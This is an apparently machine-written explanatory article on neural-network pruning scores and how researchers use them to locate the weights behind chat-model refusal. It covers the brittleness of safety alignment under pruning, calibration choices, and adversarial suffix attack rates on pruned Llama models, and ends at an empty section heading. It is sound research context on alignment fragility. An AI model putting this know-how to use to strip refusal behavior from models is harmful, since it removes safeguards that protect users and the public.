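# Using pruning scores to find the parts of a neural network that carry safety behavior

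## Pruning scores and how they are used to locate a behavior

Pruning makes a neural network smaller by deleting parts of it. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets to values that make the network's answers good. A large language model has billions of weights, and many contribute so little that the model works about as well without them. Engineers give every weight an importance score (also called its saliency), an estimate of how much the model would change if that weight were zero, and delete the weights with the lowest scores. AI safety researchers compute the same scores on examples of one behavior, such as a chat model declining to explain how to commit fraud, and treat the highest-scoring weights as candidates for the ones that produce it.

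### Weights, compression and calibration data

Most weights sit in rectangular tables, the weight matrices. A layer with matrix W receives a list of numbers x, its input activations, and computes each output number as a weighted sum:

y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + W_i3·x_3 + …

Each row of the matrix, called a neuron row, therefore holds all the weights used to compute one output number. Most language models are transformers, in which these layers make up the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and the MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. These layers hold around 99 percent of a model's weights, according to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*.

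According to *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023), a model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and needs at least five data-center GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to run. Quantization reduces the model's size by storing each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the model's sparsity. Deleting single weights (unstructured pruning) does less damage than deleting large blocks, but it leaves scattered zeros that only specialized software can take advantage of (*From Local to Global*, 2025). Structured pruning removes whole heads, channels or layers, which suits ordinary hardware. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, combines it with further training to compress a Polish-language model. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that sets two in every four consecutive weights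 to zero, which some NVIDIA chips can speed up.

Older pruning methods retrained the network after each round of deletions. That takes too much computation with billions of weights, so engineers now usually prune a finished model using calibration data, a small set of example texts on which they measure the activations. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn at random from a crawl of the web. They wanted generic text so that nothing from their test tasks would leak into the pruning. Sun and colleagues used the same set. Generic text is less suitable for studying safety, because a score reflects only what happens on the calibration texts, and random web pages presumably contain few examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request.

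It is not obvious what makes part of a network safety-relevant. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for five key steps to commit fraud. To refuse it properly, a model has to parse the request for a list of steps, recognize the illegality and the intent, and compose a suitable reply. The model needs the first and last of these abilities for every task. The weights to look for are therefore those that matter to the refusal but matter little to utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks. A network may not contain any such weights, so one has to measure the behavior's separability, which is how far it can be removed without loss of utility.

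"Neuron" usually means an output of a layer, but Wei and colleagues use the word for a single weight. *ConceptPrune* (2024), a paper on image generators, calls single weights "weight neurons" and notes that they differ from neurons in the usual sense. A claim about three percent of a model's "neurons" can therefore refer to weights in one paper and layer outputs in another.

### Magnitude and curvature

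A weight's exact pruning score is the change in error when that weight alone is deleted. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) point out in *SNIP* that computing this for m weights takes m + 1 passes over the data. That is too slow for networks with millions of weights, so every practical score approximates the exact one.

Magnitude scoring needs no data and hardly any computation, less than the other scores. The score is |w|, the size of the weight regardless of sign. The assumption is that small weights have little effect on the error, which holds if the error is about equally sensitive to a change in any weight.

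In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to replace that assumption with a calculation. They wrote the change in training error E that follows from changing each weight by an amount δ as a Taylor series:

ΔE ≈ Σ g_i·δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii·δ_i² + ½ Σ h_ij·δ_i·δ_j (over pairs i ≠ j) + higher terms

Here g_i is the slope of the error along weight i, h_ii is the curvature along it, and h_ij captures how weights i and j act on the error together. The h's form a square table, the Hessian matrix. Three assumptions cut the series down. If training has converged, the network sits at the bottom of a valley and the slopes are zero. If the valley is close to a parabola, the higher terms can go. And if the cross terms are small, the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs. Deleting a weight means δ = −w, which leaves

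saliency = ½ · h · w²

A small weight can now outrank a large one if the error curves more sharply in its direction. Computing all the curvatures takes about as much computation as computing a gradient, the set of slopes that training already uses. On a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 free parameters, the summed saliencies predicted the rise in error well until about 800 parameters, or roughly 30 percent, had been deleted. After that, the error rose more than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to the cross terms, which matter more as more parameters are deleted, and the higher-order terms, which matter once the larger weights are deleted.

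They also used the scores in a way that resembles the later search for behaviors. They charted the saliencies in an earlier network of 10,000 parameters, saw that several large groups were expendable, and cut out the entire second-to-last layer. Training error rose tenfold, but the network classified the test digits slightly better.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, published in 1993, kept the cross terms. Their Optimal Brain Surgeon lets the other weights move to make up for a deletion, and scores weight q by the error that remains after the best such adjustment:

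L_q = w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq)

The denominator contains the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. If the Hessian has no cross terms, the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage, and if all curvatures are also equal, it ranks weights by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork found strong cross terms in every problem they looked at. Their smallest case was a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or" (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). Each of the three methods deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task, and retraining did not fix the other two.

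The cost is the obstacle. The work grows with the square of the number of weights, and for a model with seven billion weights the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT makes the idea affordable by giving up on the error of the whole network. It treats each layer separately and tries to keep the layer's output on the calibration data close to what it was, that is, to minimize the squared difference between W·X and Ŵ·X, where X holds the inputs and Ŵ is the pruned matrix. This layer-wise error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Surgeon's formula needs no Taylor approximation, and its Hessian depends only on the inputs:

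score of W_ij = W_ij² / [(X·Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹]_jj

The small constant λ keeps the inversion stable. Different rows lose different weights, so treating each row exactly would require a separate matrix inversion for each one, and the total computation would grow as the fourth power of the layer's width. Frantar and Alistarh instead process the columns in a fixed order and adjust only the weights in later columns to compensate for the error. This lets them reuse one sequence of inverses for all rows, so the computation grows only as the third power. Pruning a 175-billion-weight model took about four hours on one GPU. With half its weights removed, the openly available model OPT-175B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lower being better) of 8.21, compared with 8.35 for the intact model. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity raised perplexity to about 43,000.

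### SNIP and Wanda

Most of the work on locating safety behavior uses two cheaper scores. SNIP, the method of Lee and colleagues, attaches an imaginary switch c to each weight, with c = 1 for a weight that is present and c = 0 for a deleted one. Flipping every switch in turn would again take millions of passes. The slope of the loss with respect to the switch, however, comes out of a single forward and backward pass for all weights at once, and it equals the weight times its gradient:

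SNIP score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

This assumes that the slope of the loss at the weight's current value predicts how the loss changes as the weight goes to zero. The prediction is inaccurate if the loss curves along the way.

Using slopes to score weights seems to conflict with Optimal Brain Damage, which dropped the slope terms because they are zero in a trained network. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring networks before training. Wei and colleagues score trained chat models, but they take the absolute value for each example before averaging, so slopes that would cancel across examples still count. Their loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to a chosen response after a given prompt. When the response is a refusal, the score estimates how much each weight matters to the probability of that refusal.

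Wanda, from Sun and colleagues, uses no gradient. Take a row with two weights, w₁ smaller than w₂. Magnitude pruning always deletes w₁. But if the input x₁ is much larger than x₂, the product w₁x₁ may contribute far more to the output than w₂x₂. In language models this happens all the time, because a few input features run about 100 times larger than typical ones. So Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the norm of its input, the square root of the summed squares of that input over all calibration tokens:

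S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Deleting one weight changes the row's output by W_ij·x_j at each token, and the norm of that change across tokens is exactly S_ij. When several weights are deleted, the score is only approximate because it ignores correlations between their inputs. It also assumes that the remaining weights are not adjusted. Sun and colleagues derive the score from SparseGPT's formula by setting λ to zero and keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian. They describe the result as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each row, with the row's output in place of the training error.

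Wanda then ranks each weight only against the others in its own row and deletes the same share from every row. In language models, this worked better than ranking across the whole layer, both for Wanda's score and for magnitude, but Sun and colleagues saw no such advantage in image classifiers. Wanda's scores can be computed 300 times faster than SparseGPT's, and the pruned model performs nearly as well. The intact LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0 percent on seven test tasks. With half its weights deleted, it averaged 54.9 percent under SparseGPT, 54.2 under Wanda and 46.9 under magnitude pruning.

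The SNIP and Wanda scores share most of their factors. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight W_ij at a single token is the weight's input x_j times the slope of the loss with respect to the row's output y_i. The SNIP score at that token is therefore |W_ij|·|x_j|·|∂L/∂y_i|. The first two factors are the Wanda score, and the last is the same for every weight in the row, so on a single token both scores rank the weights within a row identically. The rankings differ over longer texts because SNIP gives more weight to tokens where the loss depends on that row, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Wanda weights each token only by the size of the input, even if later parts of the network don't use the row's output.

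| Score | Quantity | Main assumption | Data and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | size of the weight | the error is equally sensitive to all weights | no data, almost free |
| Optimal Brain Damage | half the curvature times the weight squared | training has converged, weights do not interact | training data, about one gradient |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | weight squared over twice its entry in the inverse Hessian | training has converged, the error is quadratic | training data, grows with the square of the number of weights |
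| SparseGPT | the same idea, up to a constant factor, for one layer's output | preserving each layer preserves the model | calibration data, cube of the layer width |
| SNIP | size of weight times gradient | the slope predicts the effect of full removal | calibration data, one forward and backward pass |
| Wanda | size of weight times norm of its input | inputs do not vary together, other weights stay put | calibration data, one forward pass |

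### From deleting low scorers to reading high ones

The data used in these formulas need not be generic. Lee and colleagues fed SNIP a batch of 100 images of a single digit and looked at which first-layer weights survived. The surviving weights traced the shape of the digit, and with pictures of clothing they traced the outline of the garment. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that the method keeps the connections relevant to the task. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pattern of surviving weights partly reflects the input itself. The network was untrained, and a first-layer weight's gradient contains its input pixel as a factor, so any weight attached to a pixel with value zero automatically scores zero.

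Still, this was a step from compressing networks to locating behavior in them, and other papers took it further. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used SNIP's criterion to find the part of an image network responsible for a chosen feature, and *ConceptPrune* adapted Wanda to find the weights responsible for a concept in an image generator. For language models, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) treats SNIP as a standard method. It computes SNIP scores on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, selects the top-scoring 0.1 to 5 percent of parameters, and tests how disturbing them affects safety.

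Compression requires the score to rank the bottom weights correctly. Mistakes in the order of the top weights do no harm, because all of those weights are kept. Locating a behavior depends on the top of the ranking, where the approximations are weakest. Optimal Brain Damage's predictions went wrong partly because larger weights were starting to be removed, and SNIP has to extrapolate its slope furthest for the largest weights. Good compression results therefore support the low scores but don't test the high ones.

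A second difficulty is that a weight may score high on refusals because it scores high on everything. Writing a polite refusal takes grammar, and the weights behind grammar will be near the top on any text. Wei and colleagues found as much when deleting the top safety scorers ruined the model's general abilities too. Their remedy is the set difference. They compute one set of scores on a target dataset of harmful requests with refusals, and another on a utility dataset of ordinary instructions with answers, counting for Wanda only activations on the response tokens. In each row they collect S_target(q), the top q percent on the target data, and S_utility(p), the top p percent on the utility data. What they keep is

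S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_utility(p)

that is, the weights in the first set that are not in the second. This recipe is still in use. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) applies a Wanda-type score in the same way and describes the survivors, with suitable caution, as candidates "comparatively more specific to safety".

A single row with four weights is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose its inputs have the following norms on refusals and on ordinary text.

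| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Input norm, refusal data | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Wanda score, refusal data | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Input norm, ordinary data | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wanda score, ordinary data | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Weights 2 and 3 score in the top half on refusal data, and weights 1 and 2 do on ordinary data. Removing the ordinary-data set from the refusal set leaves only weight 3. Deleting it would change the row's output by 1.2 on refusal data and 0.2 on ordinary data. If the four inputs are uncorrelated, weight 3 accounts for 41 percent of the row's squared output on refusal data and 0.3 percent on ordinary data.

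An engineer might compress the same row to 50 percent sparsity without considering refusals. Magnitude pruning would delete the two smallest weights, 3 and 4. Wanda with ordinary calibration data would delete the same two because they have the lowest scores. Both methods would remove the one weight that the set difference picks out, and a test on ordinary text would show almost no damage. Calibrating on refusals alone would not solve the problem, because Wanda would then delete weights 1 and 4, and weight 1 produces nearly all of the row's ordinary output.

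The result also depends on the two cutoffs, p and q. With p at 25 percent, only weight 1 counts as a utility weight, and the set difference grows to weights 2 and 3. With p at 75 percent, weight 3 also counts as a utility weight, and the set difference is empty. The network is the same in both cases, so the percentage of a model's weights reported as "safety weights" depends partly on the choice of p and q.

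Dividing instead of subtracting avoids the cutoff on the utility side. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which tries to remove unsafe behavior, divides each component's attribution score on unsafe outputs by its score on safe outputs plus a small constant, then normalizes the result. In the example, dividing the refusal scores by the ordinary scores gives 0.25, 2, 6 and 5. Weight 3 stays on top, but weight 4, the least important on refusals, moves up to second place because its ordinary score is even smaller. The set difference would never include weight 4 at q = 50 percent.

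SNIP and Wanda both discard signs. Weight 3's score of 1.2 shows that it matters to the row's output during refusals, but not whether it pushes the model toward or away from refusing. Some later methods address this problem with signed scores.

### How a score can miss a component with a backup

All the scores above rate weights in the intact network, one at a time. This fails when two weights do the same job. Take a network with two weights, a and b, and the loss

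L = max(0, 1 − (a + b))

with a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so the loss is zero with room to spare, and a small change in either weight leaves it at zero. The gradient is zero and so are both SNIP scores. The curvature is zero as well, so Optimal Brain Damage gives the same verdict. Even the slow, exact method of deleting one weight and measuring again finds nothing, since a sum of 1 is still enough. Delete both, and the loss jumps to 1.

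A pruning program that uses these scores would rank a and b as the two most dispensable weights and might well delete both. A researcher using the scores to look for the source of the behavior would overlook them. Each weight does get a score of 1 under magnitude, and would under Wanda if both inputs have norm 1, but only because neither score depends on the loss. The scores would be just as high if nothing depended on the sum.

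Real language models contain such arrangements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the right name. Ablating (removing) them lowers the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads that were nearly inactive before now produce the name instead. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

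Gong and colleagues also prove that better formulas of the same type cannot fully solve this. They construct a network in which a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed alone. Any score built from those quantities must give the two the same value. What distinguishes them is a second measurement, taken after the main components are gone. Their method scores each candidate u by

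growth = (effect of removing u once the set S is gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

In the two-weight example with S = {a}, the growth for b is 1 − 0 = 1. In GPT-2 small, this score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. However, computing growth requires knowing S in advance. Earlier researchers had already identified S for the name-writing task, but for refusal in a large chat model, S would be what we are trying to find.

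### Necessary, sufficient, specific

The claim that high-scoring weights are responsible for the behavior can mean at least three things, each with its own test.

The weights are necessary if the behavior disappears without them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard test, which is ablation. A high score is a prediction that this test will succeed, and it still takes the actual deletion to find out. Deleting anything does some harm, though, so the comparison has to be with a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this into their measure:

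necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model

Researchers draw the random set from outside the chosen set and match it in number and kind of components. A model that produces only gibberish no longer refuses anything, so a falling refusal rate is evidence that the chosen components carry refusal only if the model can still answer ordinary questions.

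A set is sufficient if the behavior occurs with that set alone active. This can't be tested directly for a small share of a model's weights, because the model would produce no text with only those weights active. Researchers working with activations use patching instead. They run the model on an input where the behavior is absent, overwrite the activations of the chosen components with values recorded on an input where it is present, and see whether the behavior appears. If it does, they have shown that the set can cause the behavior. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding more than this, since other sets may work equally well and the model may not need this one. In the two-weight example, a and b are each sufficient but not necessary, and only the pair is both sufficient and necessary.

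Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how often separate groups of units can each change a model's answer by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected units in small language models. The units were single activations inside MLP blocks. The questions had two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar, and patching in values from the first step alone made the models answer "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, four of the twelve units were enough for that question. For some questions, calling any one subset "the" mechanism would be arbitrary, because two subsets with no unit in common could each flip the answer. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, counting only questions that the full group of 12 flipped.

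The third claim is that a set is specific, meaning that removing it harms the behavior and leaves other things alone. Safety researchers care most about this claim, and the set difference is meant to build in specificity from the start. Li and Subramani measured specificity on six tasks in five models by comparing how much accuracy a task loses when its own components are removed with how much it loses when another task's are. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points under integrated gradients and 5.4 under relevance propagation, their two scoring methods. Most of these sets passed the necessity test, but because they were necessary for nearly everything. Single units inside the MLP blocks were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the units selected varied from one example of a task to the next. Under integrated gradients, the units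 that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9 percent of any one example's set, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and blocks. Single weights are smaller still, so using them should improve specificity but may well reduce consistency.

Even a clean removal test can wrongly suggest that units are specific to a behavior. In another experiment, on questions about capital cities, Yavuz zeroed 12 selected units in Qwen3-0.6B. The model's margin for the right answer fell by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random units had no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. Yavuz then replaced the selected units' values with values recorded on questions about other capitals, and the margin barely changed. The units had been supplying a nearly constant signal that the answer relied on, and they showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.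 Zeroing a weight has the same problem, because it removes both the constant part of the weight's contribution and the part that varies with the request. Removing a set of weights could therefore reduce refusal more than removing random weights does, even if the set has nothing to do with telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The set difference guards against this only for abilities that its utility data cover. A weight remains after the subtraction if its utility score ranks below the top p percent on those instructions and answers. If the utility data contain no poetry or no Polish, weights that matter for poetry or Polish can end up among the supposed safety weights, and the later utility benchmark will not reveal the mistake unless it tests those abilities.

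## Image classifiers: which examples pruning damages most

A pruned network can nearly match the original's average accuracy but still lose a specific ability, if its new errors fall on a small part of the test data. This concern comes from image classification, where Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that the small loss of accuracy from pruning was spread unevenly over classes and images.

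### Images on which dense and pruned networks disagree

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points will classify some images differently even without pruning, so Hooker and colleagues compared populations of networks. They trained 30 networks from separate starts for each setting, which was either dense (unpruned) or pruned by magnitude to between 30 and 90 percent sparsity. They pruned the networks gradually during training, so the remaining weights had time to adjust. The main dataset was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

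The test for each class was whether its accuracy had changed differently from overall accuracy, at the 5 percent significance level. Some classes gained relative to overall accuracy and others lost, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

An image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE, if the label that the dense networks give it most often differs from the label that the pruned networks give it most often. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so an auditor can look for PIEs in unlabeled data. For the same reason, a PIE is not necessarily a mistake introduced by pruning, since the dense networks may have been the ones that were wrong.

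| ImageNet networks | Accuracy (%) | Classes that moved differently | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32-bit | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

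Quantization damaged classes less unevenly than heavy pruning did. Even the worse of the two 8-bit methods affected fewer classes than pruning half the weights. But the 16-bit results suggest that many of the PIEs are noise. Those networks nearly match the dense ones in accuracy but still produce 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning 30 percent of the weights does. The class counts also include noise, because testing 1,000 classes at the 5 percent significance level should flag about 50 by chance. The table doesn't compare two dense populations, which would have measured this noise directly. The results at 70 and 90 percent sparsity are well above the noise level.

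Pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs) are hard to classify even without pruning. Dense networks correctly classified 39.8 percent of the PIEs found at 90 percent sparsity, compared with 76.8 percent of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues also had 85 volunteers describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs. The volunteers judged that 44 percent of the PIEs required a fine distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the other images. They found several objects in 59 percent of the PIEs and 40 percent of the other images, and a wrong or inadequate label on 20 percent of the PIEs and 9 percent of the others. Blur and similar defects were about equally common in both groups.

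Some of this follows from the definition of a PIE. If the dense networks split 16 to 14 over an image's label, a couple of changed predictions can make it a PIE, while an image on which all 30 agree needs a large shift. PIEs will therefore tend to be images the dense networks were already unsure about. The finding is just as useful for an audit, but it shows that pruning affects borderline cases, which are not always rare.

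### Error rates by group in a face dataset

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of pruning across groups of people. They trained networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to classify whether a person has blond hair, and broke down the errors by the dataset's yes-or-no labels for "male" and "young". At 95 percent sparsity, overall error rose from 5.30 to 6.61 percent. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of non-blond people the network classifies as blond, and the false negative rate is the share of blond people it classifies as non-blond.

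| Group | Error, dense → pruned (%) | Change in points | Relative change | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30 → 6.61 | +1.31 | +24.6% | 2.73 → 3.08 | 22.03 → 29.57 |
| Male | 2.37 → 2.95 | +0.58 | +24.5% | 0.93 → 1.39 | 62.65 → 67.92 |
| Not male | 7.15 → 8.92 | +1.77 | +24.7% | 4.12 → 4.39 | 19.09 → 26.78 |
| Young | 5.17 → 6.23 | +1.06 | +20.6% | 2.59 → 2.67 | 21.35 → 28.57 |
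| Not young | 5.73 → 7.78 | +2.05 | +35.8% | 3.18 → 4.32 | 24.47 → 33.13 |
| Male and young | 2.28 → 2.47 | +0.19 | +8.0% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 60.45 → 66.02 |
| Male and not young | 2.50 → 3.73 | +1.23 | +49.1% | 1.12 → 2.25 | 66.87 → 71.53 |

The effect of pruning differs most clearly by age. Older people started with a slightly higher error rate, and it rose by about twice as many points as young people's did. Total error rose by the same proportion for men as for everyone else, but the false positive rate rose by 50 percent for men and 6 percent for the rest. Hooker and colleagues emphasize the false positive result and link it to the scarcity of blond men, who make up only 0.85 percent of the training set.

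That explanation doesn't fit well, because a false positive is a non-blond person labeled blond, and non-blond men are common in CelebA. Errors on blond men, the rare group, count toward the false negative rate for men, which rose by 5.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for everyone else. The dense network already missed 63 percent of blond men, so most of the harm to this group came before pruning.

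### Why a group with steep slopes loses more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical account. It starts from the same Taylor expansion as Optimal Brain Damage, but computes the loss on one group's examples only. Let Δ be the list of changes that pruning makes to the weights. For group a, with slopes g_a and Hessian H_a, the change in loss is

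R(a) ≈ g_a·Δ + ½ Δᵀ·H_a·Δ

The slope term is largest if Δ points straight uphill for the group, in which case it equals the length of g_a times the length of Δ. The curvature term is largest if Δ lies along the direction in which the group's loss curves most. Writing λ_a for the curvature in that direction gives an upper bound:

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖·‖Δ‖ + ½ λ_a·‖Δ‖² + higher terms

Pruning changes the weights by the same Δ for everyone, so the bound differs between groups only through their slopes and curvatures.

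Training brings the average slope over all the data to zero, but the slope for each group can remain nonzero. Suppose group A supplies 90 percent of the examples and group B 10 percent, with average slopes g_A and g_B. Then 0.9·g_A + 0.1·g_B = 0, so B's slope must be nine times as long as A's and point in the opposite direction. A small step that helps B a lot would therefore hurt A a little. Tran and colleagues also show that a group's slope tends to be longer when the network makes larger errors on that group.

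Curvature depends on how confident the network's predictions are. For a two-class classifier that assigns probability p to one class, the bound on λ_a contains the factor p·(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A group with many examples near the decision boundary can therefore have high curvature, which agrees with what the volunteers saw in PIEs.

For example, suppose Δ has length 0.1. If A has a slope of length 0.1 and a curvature of 2, its bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If B has a slope of length 0.9 and a curvature of 10, its bound is 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14.

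A bound only limits how much the loss can rise. With two groups, the slopes point in opposite directions, so the first term raises one group's loss and lowers the other's. The smaller group's loss changes more, but the formula doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. The expansion is also least reliable at high sparsity, where Δ is large and the reported damage is greatest.

Tran and colleagues tested this explanation on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that they grouped by ethnicity. They used magnitude pruning and averaged the results over ten runs. The largest group, with 42 percent of the images, kept or gained accuracy as sparsity rose. The smallest, with 7 percent, started with low accuracy and lost much of it. Smaller groups had larger gradients, higher curvature and lower accuracy. Because group size, gradient size and curvature varied together across only five groups, the test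 can't separate their effects on accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to retrain with a penalty that pushes every group toward the same average loss. Equalizing slopes and curvatures directly would follow the theory more closely, but it took over ten times as long. In a small network at 90 percent sparsity, retraining after pruning cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9 to 47.2 percent. At 70 percent sparsity, the gap widened from 15.2 to 16.3 points. Larger networks had narrower gaps and overall accuracy close to that of ordinary pruning. The method needs a group label for every training example.

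Medical images show the link between rarity and pruning damage more clearly. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions using four methods. Performance on rare conditions generally fell earlier and further than on common ones under all four, including random deletion. SNIP preserved rare classes best, but the comparison is unfair because the SNIP networks had further training after pruning and the magnitude-pruned and randomly pruned networks did not.

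### Is refusal like a rare group?

Pruned chat models refuse less. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), for example, removing whole layers reduced refusal of unsafe prompts from between 66 and 97 percent to between 29 and 51 percent. The image results suggest, but do not show, that refusal behaves like another rare class. Pruning could damage refusal because the network stores rarely trained behavior in a way that any pruning damages easily (fragility), or because the calibration data leaves refusals out (omission), as in the earlier four-weight example. The image experiments are evidence only about fragility, since magnitude and random pruning use no calibration data.

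Refusal may not be fragile in the same way. Safety training concentrates on it, and a chat model may assign very high probability to refusing a blunt request. A disguised request would lie closer to the boundary between refusing and complying. To test for fragility, one would compute the slopes and curvatures of the loss on refusals and ordinary answers in the intact model, prune without calibration data, and check whether the loss rises more on refusals than on ordinary answers that were equally probable before pruning. To test whether the damage comes from omitting refusals from the calibration text, one would prune the same model twice with the same score and sparsity, replacing a small part of the text with refusals in one run. Both tests need a measure of how much disagreement arises by chance, which the ImageNet table lacks.

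Average accuracy can also hide changes in language models' answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compression changes similar numbers of answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so the score stays nearly the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 145 evaluations in which the compressed model's accuracy exactly matched the original's. In half of them, more than 7 percent of the items had changed between right and wrong.

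Evidence that rare things suffer most is mixed:

- Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the PIE analysis on two older kinds of text classifier. PIEs occurred in common and rare classes alike, and were slightly longer and harder to read than other texts.
- Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Mild compression preserved popular and obscure facts about equally well. Under stronger compression, popular facts tended to lose the larger share of their original accuracy, the reverse of the image result.
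- Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked heavily quantized models to define words. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost more rare words than common ones, but most models above 3 billion kept both.

Singh and colleagues see no conflict with Wu's result, because the larger models were also robust in their tests and the popularity of a fact is a different measure from the frequency of a word. Even so, rarity alone poorly predicts what a large language model will lose.

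There is stronger evidence that pruning damages abilities omitted from the calibration data. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 60 percent sparsity with SparseGPT. With generic web text as calibration data, the model kept 0.4 percent of its original score on programming tasks. With an equal mix of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics, it kept 52.3 percent. Average commonsense accuracy differed by less than 3 points across the four calibration sets, so testing only commonsense would not have revealed the loss. With Wanda, another pruning method, the same change of data raised the share of the programming score kept only from 1.3 to 14.7 percent. Programming ability is apparently also fragile in itself, and better calibration data can't fully make up for that.

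Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a similar comparison for refusal. They pruned two Llama chat models to 50 percent sparsity with Wanda, calibrating on either harmful requests with refusals or ordinary instructions with no safety-related prompts. They then attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model more likely to comply.

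| Successful suffix attacks | Intact | Calibrated on refusals | Calibrated without safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1% | 4% | 13% |

On plain harmful requests, the choice of calibration data made no difference for Llama 2 (17 percent with either set) and little difference for Llama 3 (1 percent versus 4 percent). This would be expected if pruning mainly affects requests near the boundary. But the test used only 100 harmful requests, and the two calibration sets differ in topic and style as well as in refusals, so it is unclear how much adding a few refusals to ordinary calibration data would help.

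## Refusal in Llama 2 chat models

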